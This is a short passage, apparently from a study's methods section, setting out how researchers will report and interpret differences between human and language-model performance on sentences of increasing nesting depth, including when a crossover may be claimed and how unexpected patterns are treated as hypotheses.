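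If the two scales disagree, the researchers report both and don't claim that nesting affects either people or the model more. They claim a crossover only if the model is ahead at one level and behind at another, with each gap larger than chance would explain. They treat any other pattern they notice, such as an odd recovery at level 4, as a hypothesis to test with new sentences and new people.
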